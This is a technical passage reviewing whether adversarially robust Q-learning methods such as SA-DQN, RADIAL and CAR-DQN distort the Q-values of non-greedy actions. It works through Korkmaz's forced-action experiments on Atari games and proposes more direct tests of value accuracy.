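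Zhang and colleagues also allow cross-entropy in place of the penalty with a floor. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the margin widens, though ever more slowly. In the original example, if the loss allows for the worst perturbation of each rival action separately, it drops from 1.329 to 1.241 over the two states. At a weight of 1, this drop of 0.088 is again much larger than the 0.0056 increase in the rest of the loss.

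Other designs avoid the problem in this example. RADIAL's adversarial loss is zero for the correct parameters, because the actions' values are too far apart for an attack to bring them close. The temporal-difference loss is also zero for these parameters, so no others can have a lower total loss. The adaptive weight of Andam and colleagues should have a similar effect once the agent meets its robustness target, though they tested it only on policy networks.

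### Which actions the training data contain

Korkmaz's temporal-difference loss gives equal weight to all six combinations of state and action. A trained agent mostly takes its greedy action, so its replay buffer contains few examples of non-greedy actions. The distortion therefore adds less to a loss computed from that buffer, since nearly all of the increase in Korkmaz's loss came from the non-greedy actions.

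Suppose the agent picks a random action 10% of the time. The $0.56\lambda^2$ term in the original example then drops to $0.065\lambda^2$. At $\kappa = 0.02$ and without a floor, the loss is now lowest at $\lambda \approx 0.23$ instead of 0.04, and the values in $s_1$ there are 1.23, 0.12 and 0.09. The two lower-valued actions have swapped order again, even at a weight that SA-DQN uses.

The theorem also compares total losses as if training could adjust the targets freely. In practice the target network is frozen between refreshes, which can make the overestimation worse. Suppose that the agent always takes the greedy action, that its value can move freely, and that the penalty has not reached its floor in any state. With the Huber loss, each round of training settles where the pull of the temporal-difference loss balances the push of the penalty:

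$$Q(s,a^*) - \text{target} = \kappa.$$

After the next refresh, the target includes the inflated value of the next state, and the network adds another $\kappa$. The values end up as if every step gave an extra reward of $\kappa$, an overestimate of $\kappa/(1-\gamma)$. With $\kappa = 0.02$, the overestimate is 0.2 for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 2 for $\gamma = 0.99$. Zhang and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.99$ and clipped all rewards to between −1 and 1, so an error of 2 would be large.

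A floor can stop this growth, because the penalty no longer pushes in any state where the margin has reached $c$. But the margin can also widen because the values of the other actions fall, and an agent that rarely takes those actions has little data to correct them. The best action's value may then return to its correct level while the other values stay too low.

### How far the theorem reaches

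Theorem 3.7 shows that a robustness penalty can distort Q-values by comparing two sets of parameters in one small environment. It doesn't show how often this happens or that training would reach the distorted values. A small distortion lowers the penalty linearly but raises the rest of the loss only quadratically, which suggests that some distortion is common wherever the penalty is active. Its size depends on $\kappa$, $c$, the action gaps and the data, and can only be determined by measuring trained agents.

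The theorem also does not cover methods that learn worst-case Q-values, such as WocaR-RL. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) examines another such method, pessimistic Q-learning, which uses worst-case reasoning both to learn its values and to choose its actions. The values these methods learn are supposed to differ from $Q^*$, so the difference is not in itself an error.

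CAR-DQN is designed to learn $Q^*$, and its loss does not reward a wide gap between the actions' Q-values. In the original example, the distortion with $\lambda = 0.1$ raises CAR-DQN's largest error from 0.1 to 0.19, so its loss is lower at the correct values. Korkmaz nevertheless also found inaccurate Q-values in Atari agents trained with CAR-DQN, which Theorem 3.7 cannot explain.

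## How accurate the Q-values of robustly trained agents are

Theory cannot determine how much robust training distorts Q-values in practice. Most of the published measurements come from Korkmaz, and the first predate the theorems. In *Inaccuracy of State-Action Value Function For Non-Optimal Actions* (2021), Korkmaz compared a standard Double DQN agent with an SA-DQN agent by making each take its second-ranked action. In 2026, Korkmaz extended the test to the last-ranked action and to agents trained with RADIAL and CAR-DQN.

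### The forced-action test

In each state, Korkmaz orders the actions by the network's Q-values, from the greedy action $a_1$ down to the last-ranked action $a_w$. During an episode, the agent has to take $a_2$ in a random fraction $\Omega$ of the states it visits and takes $a_1$ in all the others. Other episodes do the same with $a_w$. The drop in score is

$$P = \frac{\text{clean score} - \text{score with forced actions}}{\text{clean score} - \text{lowest possible score}}.$$

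If the clean score is 1,300, the lowest possible score is 0, and the agent scores 650 with forced actions, the drop is 0.5. Korkmaz plots the drop against $\Omega$ from 0 to 1 and computes the area under the curve. If the drop rose in a straight line from 0 to 1, the area would be 0.5.

If a network correctly ranks the actions below its top choice, forcing the agent to take the last-ranked action should reduce performance more than forcing it to take the second-ranked one. The table gives the areas with their standard errors. The robustly trained agents appear to be SA-DQN agents.

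| Game | Agent | Second-ranked action | Last-ranked action | Last minus second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | Standard | 0.191 ± 0.040 | 0.398 ± 0.011 | +0.207 |
| | Robustly trained | 0.449 ± 0.007 | 0.311 ± 0.011 | −0.138 |
| Road Runner | Standard | 0.247 ± 0.009 | 0.393 ± 0.002 | +0.146 |
| | Robustly trained | 0.414 ± 0.015 | 0.345 ± 0.011 | −0.069 |
| Freeway | Standard | 0.302 ± 0.007 | 0.311 ± 0.010 | +0.009 |
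| | Robustly trained | 0.351 ± 0.009 | 0.241 ± 0.007 | −0.110 |

The standard agents rank their losing actions in the expected order in BankHeist and Road Runner. In Freeway, the difference of 0.009 is smaller than its standard error of about 0.012, so the test gives no real evidence that the standard agent ranks these actions correctly. The robustly trained agents reverse the order in all three games. Even the smallest reversal, in Road Runner, is more than three times its standard error.

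These errors probably reflect differences between episodes (the 2021 version averaged over ten) rather than between training runs. A network might learn a poor ranking by chance and repeat it across many states. If each agent independently had an even chance of learning a reversed order for its losing actions, all three would do so one time in eight. Testing several separately trained agents per game would rule this out.

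For the other two methods, Korkmaz reports curves but no areas. When forced to take its second-ranked action, Korkmaz's RADIAL agent lost more performance than the standard agent in both BankHeist and Road Runner. When forced to take its last-ranked action, which Korkmaz tested only in Road Runner, it lost less. CAR-DQN, which Korkmaz calls Optimal Robust Policy (ORP), also lost more than the standard agent with the second-ranked action and less with the last-ranked one. The CAR-DQN result is more surprising because that method is designed to learn $Q^*$. But these comparisons with a standard agent are weaker evidence than a reversed order within one agent.

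### Why the reversed order matters more than the larger drop

Korkmaz takes the larger drop for the second-ranked action as a sign that the robustly trained agent's values are less accurate. But an accurate network predicts what its own agent will lose by taking that action, and the robustly trained agent may really lose more.

Suppose the top two Q-values in some state are 10.0 and 9.9 for a standard agent, but 10.0 and 7.0 for a robustly trained agent that plays differently afterwards. If forcing the second action lowers the standard agent's return by 0.1 and the robustly trained agent's by 3, both networks estimate the difference between the actions exactly. Korkmaz also found larger action gaps in the robustly trained networks, so their Q-values predict a larger drop in return.

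The comparison between agents would be more informative if both played in nearly the same way. Each action would then actually reduce the return by nearly the same amount for both, so the agent that lost less from its second choice would have ranked a better action second. Their similar scores make it plausible that they play alike, but two agents can reach the same score while playing differently.

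A reversed order is much harder to explain away, because both actions are the same agent's. However large the true gaps are, taking the last-ranked action should reduce performance at least as much as taking the second-ranked one.

The reversal also doesn't quite fit Korkmaz's interpretation that robust training gives random values to every action except the top-ranked one. If those values were random in every state, the second-ranked and last-ranked actions would be equally bad on average, and the two areas would be about the same. A consistent reversal must therefore come from either a systematic cause or the chance described above. SA-DQN's penalty might be a systematic cause. It lowers the value of the greedy action's closest competitor but not the values of much worse actions, so good alternatives could end up ranked below bad ones. Nobody seems to have checked whether this happens in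 trained agents.

### One forced action and many

A Q-value predicts the return after the agent takes an action once and then goes back to its policy. When $\Omega$ is small, the forced actions are far apart, and the test comes close to measuring that return. When $\Omega$ is close to 1, the agent almost always takes its second-ranked action, so it follows a different policy and visits different states. The area under the curve gives every $\Omega$ the same weight, but the drops are larger at high $\Omega$. If the drop is proportional to $\Omega$, three quarters of the area comes from values of $\Omega$ above 0.5, where the agent takes the forced action in most states.

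Even an agent with perfect Q-values can therefore fail the test. Suppose a robot walks along a cliff path and has three actions.

- Walking on earns 1 per step.
- Stepping towards the edge earns 0. From the edge, walking on earns 1 and brings the robot back to the path, but either of the other actions makes it fall, after which it earns −1 at every step.
- Stumbling earns −0.5 and leaves the robot on the path.

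On the path, a single step towards the edge takes 1 off the robot's total score and a single stumble takes off 1.5, so a correct network ranks stumbling last. But over 100 steps, a robot that always stumbles scores −50, while a robot that always has to take its second-ranked action falls on the second step and scores −99.

Bellemare and colleagues noticed the same mismatch. In their cake example, the optimal Q-value of eating describes an agent that eats once and then abstains forever, which no fixed policy does. They propose a different learning rule, the consistent Bellman operator, which computes values as if an agent that returns to the same state repeats its action. The value of a suboptimal action then includes some of the loss from repeating it. A forced-action test with a high $\Omega$ would be a fairer test of these values than of ordinary Q-values.

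One of Korkmaz's results makes the cliff-path explanation less likely. For one robustly trained agent, the second-ranked action lowered performance more than the last-ranked one at every value of $\Omega$, including low ones. At $\Omega = 0.05$, an Atari agent that chooses 15 actions a second takes a forced action about every 1.3 seconds, which often leaves it time to recover. The curves start from the same point, though, so the differences at low $\Omega$ must be small.

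The test also measures the final score, whereas the network predicts discounted reward. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 decisions (about seven seconds) away has a weight of 37%, and one 500 decisions away has a weight below 1%. The correct Q-value of an action that loses the game a minute later can therefore be almost the same as that of the best action. Clipping rewards to between −1 and 1, as Zhang and colleagues did for SA-DQN, also makes a large bonus count the same as a small one. But standard agents usually train with similar settings, and their Q-values were in the right order in two of the three games, so these mismatches are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

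### Higher values at similar scores

Korkmaz plotted the Q-value of the greedy action over the states of an episode. The robustly trained networks gave higher values than the standard network, although the agents obtained similar scores. Networks trained with RADIAL showed the same pattern. Korkmaz concludes that robust training causes networks to overestimate Q-values.

Comparing two networks' Q-values with each other does not test either network against a measured return. Agents with similar scores can also have different discounted returns. Suppose one agent earns a reward of 1 every 10 steps for 1,000 steps, and another earns it every 20 steps for 2,000 steps. Both score 100. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the first agent's correct values are around $0.1/0.01 = 10$ for most of the episode, and the second agent's are around 5. Even if both networks were accurate, a plot of their Q-values would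 show the first far above the second.

The standard agent is an unreliable baseline because it is a Double DQN agent, and Double DQN usually overestimates Q-values. Nagarajan and colleagues measured this directly by recording the network's prediction for every action the agent took in its test episodes and subtracting the discounted return that followed. On average, Double DQN overestimated in all of the 57 Atari games except Montezuma's Revenge.

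This bias strengthens Korkmaz's argument. If the standard network's values are already too high, and a robustly trained agent with the same discounted return has even higher values, then the robust network overestimates by more. So the conclusion is probably right if the discounted returns are similar and both networks use the same discount factor and reward scale. The size of the overestimation is unknown.

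A result from another group offers some support. The gap term that Wang and colleagues designed for CAMP also caused overestimation when they added it directly to the temporal-difference loss. That term resembles SA-DQN's penalty because both reward a margin between the greedy action's Q-value and those of the other actions.

A high score is weak evidence that an agent's Q-values are accurate. Nagarajan and colleagues tested their method with two entirely separate networks and with two Q-functions that shared most of their layers. The separate networks reduced overestimation so much that the values were often too low. The shared-layer version overestimated more, but it scored 31% higher than Double DQN on their main summary measure, compared with 23% higher for the separate networks. CAR-DQN's high returns, with and without attacks, are therefore compatible with Korkmaz's finding that its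 values are inaccurate.

### Larger action gaps

The robustly trained networks also had larger action gaps, so the greedy action stood out more. Korkmaz normalised the Q-values before comparing them because their overall level differs between networks. A normalised gap is no longer an amount of return, so it can't be checked against the return lost when an agent is forced to take a particular action.

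Korkmaz found larger action gaps together with higher Q-values, whereas earlier work had expected larger gaps to go with more accurate values. Bellemare and colleagues suggested that larger gaps reduce the upward bias caused by taking the maximum in the learning target. This bias is strongest when several actions have nearly equal values. Their gap-increasing methods gave more realistic values than DQN in one episode of Space Invaders.

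The two findings are compatible, because there are two ways to widen a gap. Suppose two actions are both worth 20, and the estimate of each action's value is independently 1 too high or 1 too low, with equal probability. The larger estimate is 21 three times out of four and 19 otherwise, so it averages 20.5.

| Change to the estimates | Average gap between the two actions | Average of the larger estimate | Bias |
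|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.5 | +0.5 |
| Lower the second action by 2 | 2 | 20 | 0 |
| Raise the first action by 2 | 2 | 22 | +2 |

*Robust Action Gap Increasing with Clipped Advantage Learning* (2022) explains that advantage learning ideally widens the action gap by lowering the values of the other actions. SA-DQN's penalty falls whichever way the gap widens, so it can also raise the best action's value. A larger gap alone is therefore not evidence that training has damaged the Q-values or that they are accurate.

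### A more direct test

The forced-action test checks the order of the actions but not the size of their values. We can compare four possible networks in state C from the earlier sections, where the three actions are truly worth 10.0, 9.9 and 2.0. The drops in return are those from forcing an action once.

| Network's values for actions 1, 2 and 3 | Cost of its second-ranked action | Cost of its last-ranked action | Errors |
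|---|---|---|---|
| 10.0, 9.9, 2.0 | 0.1 | 8.0 | None |
| 15.0, 14.9, 7.0 | 0.1 | 8.0 | All values 5 too high |
| 10.0, 5.0, 4.9 | 0.1 | 8.0 | Action 2 is 4.9 too low, action 3 is 2.9 too high |
| 10.0, 3.0, 4.0 | 8.0 | 0.1 | Action 2 is 6.9 too low, action 3 is 2.0 too high |

Forcing actions can't distinguish the first three networks, but comparing each Q-value with the average discounted return after forcing that action once would reveal every error in the table. Korkmaz describes forcing a single action in a random state as a way to check that the drops come in the right order, but reports results only for the version that forces actions in a fraction $\Omega$ of the states.

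Testing the Q-values directly would take a modest amount of compute. A researcher can save the state of an Atari game, force an action, let the agent play on greedily and then restore the saved state to try the next action. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards of at most 1, everything after the first 1,000 steps adds less than 0.005 to the return, so each run can stop there. Testing six actions in 1,000 states would take six million steps, the same number as SA-DQN's training, but without any learning.

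That count assumes a deterministic game, where one run per action is enough. Many researchers now add randomness by making the emulator sometimes repeat the previous action. If returns then vary with a standard deviation of 2, confirming that one action is better than another by 0.1 takes about 3,000 runs of each. A difference of 9 would be obvious after a handful of runs, so the test needs the fewest runs in the states where mistakes matter most.

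This test should use clean observations for agents whose networks are supposed to predict the clean return, such as SA-DQN, RADIAL and CAR-DQN agents. WocaR-RL's worst-attack critic would need a test under the strongest attack.

As of December 2026, no independent group appears to have repeated Korkmaz's measurements, and the researchers behind SA-DQN, RADIAL and CAR-DQN do not seem to have published a reply. Korkmaz's survey of generalisation repeats the claim that robustly trained agents learn inaccurate values, but it cites only Korkmaz's own studies for this. The evidence that these agents rank actions in the wrong order therefore comes from one researcher, and the numerical results cover three games and probably one training method. This is still enough evidence that anyone who wants to use these networks' values for actions other than the highest-valued one should have to show that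 those values are accurate.

### Who needs values for actions not taken

Korkmaz argues that the values of actions an agent doesn't choose matter because people have such values too. Brain-imaging studies have found signals for the value of options a person considered but did not choose. Korkmaz concludes that standard reinforcement learning is "naturally aligned with human decision-making processes" and that robust training undoes this alignment. The analogy doesn't show that an agent needs these values to act well.

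Bellemare and colleagues describe a "lazy" learning rule that updates many Q-values only when doing so would affect the greedy policy. The values of suboptimal actions can then stay wrong forever, but the agent still learns to act optimally if its Q-values are stored exactly in a table.

A safety filter, however, may rely on the values of actions the agent doesn't choose. If it blocks the greedy action, the obvious fallback is the second-ranked one. Judging by the areas in Korkmaz's table, a filter that blocked the robustly trained agents' actions at random would have done better to fall back on their last-ranked action than on their second-ranked one. A real filter would block actions in particular, probably dangerous, states, and no one has measured how accurate the ranking is in those states.

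Other systems let an agent take any action whose value is close enough to the best, which leaves room for a second aim such as saving fuel. Suppose the rule permits actions with values within 1 of the highest. In state C, it should permit actions 1 and 2. If the network's values for actions 1, 2 and 3 are 10.0, 8.5 and 9.2, the rule permits actions 1 and 3 instead, and taking action 3 lowers the return by 8. The agent's ordinary play would not reveal this problem, because its greedy action is correct.

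People who want an explanation may also ask about actions the agent did not take. AIhub's *Exploring counterfactuals in continuous-action reinforcement learning* (2025) gives the example of an agent that administers insulin to a diabetic patient, where it is rarely clear how a different choice would have changed the outcome. The agent's Q-values provide a quick answer, but that answer is wrong if robust training has distorted them. Running the alternative in a simulator avoids this problem, if a good simulator exists. Some explanations don't need Q-values. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) describes explanations that tell a user what would have to change in the input for the output to change, which require knowing only which action the agent would choose.

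Researchers also reuse Q-values for new purposes. Korkmaz's survey describes methods that transfer value functions from one task to a similar one, where an action that used to lose may now be the best. It also describes recovering the rewards behind an expert's behaviour from a learned Q-function. In a deterministic environment with ordinary Q-values, the Bellman equation gives

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

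In the two-state example, going from B to A has a value of 16.2, and the best action in A is worth 18, so the recovered reward is $16.2 - 0.9 \times 18 = 0$, which is correct. If the network's value for this suboptimal action were 12, the recovered reward would be −4.2, so the full error of 4.2 in the value would carry over to the reward.

Some tests of robustness also depend on the Q-values being accurate. Pattanaik and colleagues pushed the agent towards its lowest-valued action, which assumes that this action is the most harmful. In BankHeist, however, the SA-DQN agent lost less from that action (an area of 0.311) than from its second-ranked one (0.449), which is probably also easier to trigger. The greedy worst-case reward, which Oikarinen and colleagues used to compare RADIAL with SA-DQN, has the same weakness because it makes the agent take the lowest-valued action that the bounds don't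 rule out. Inaccurate values can therefore make an agent look more robust than it is. An adversary that learns from the rewards the agent collects doesn't have this problem.
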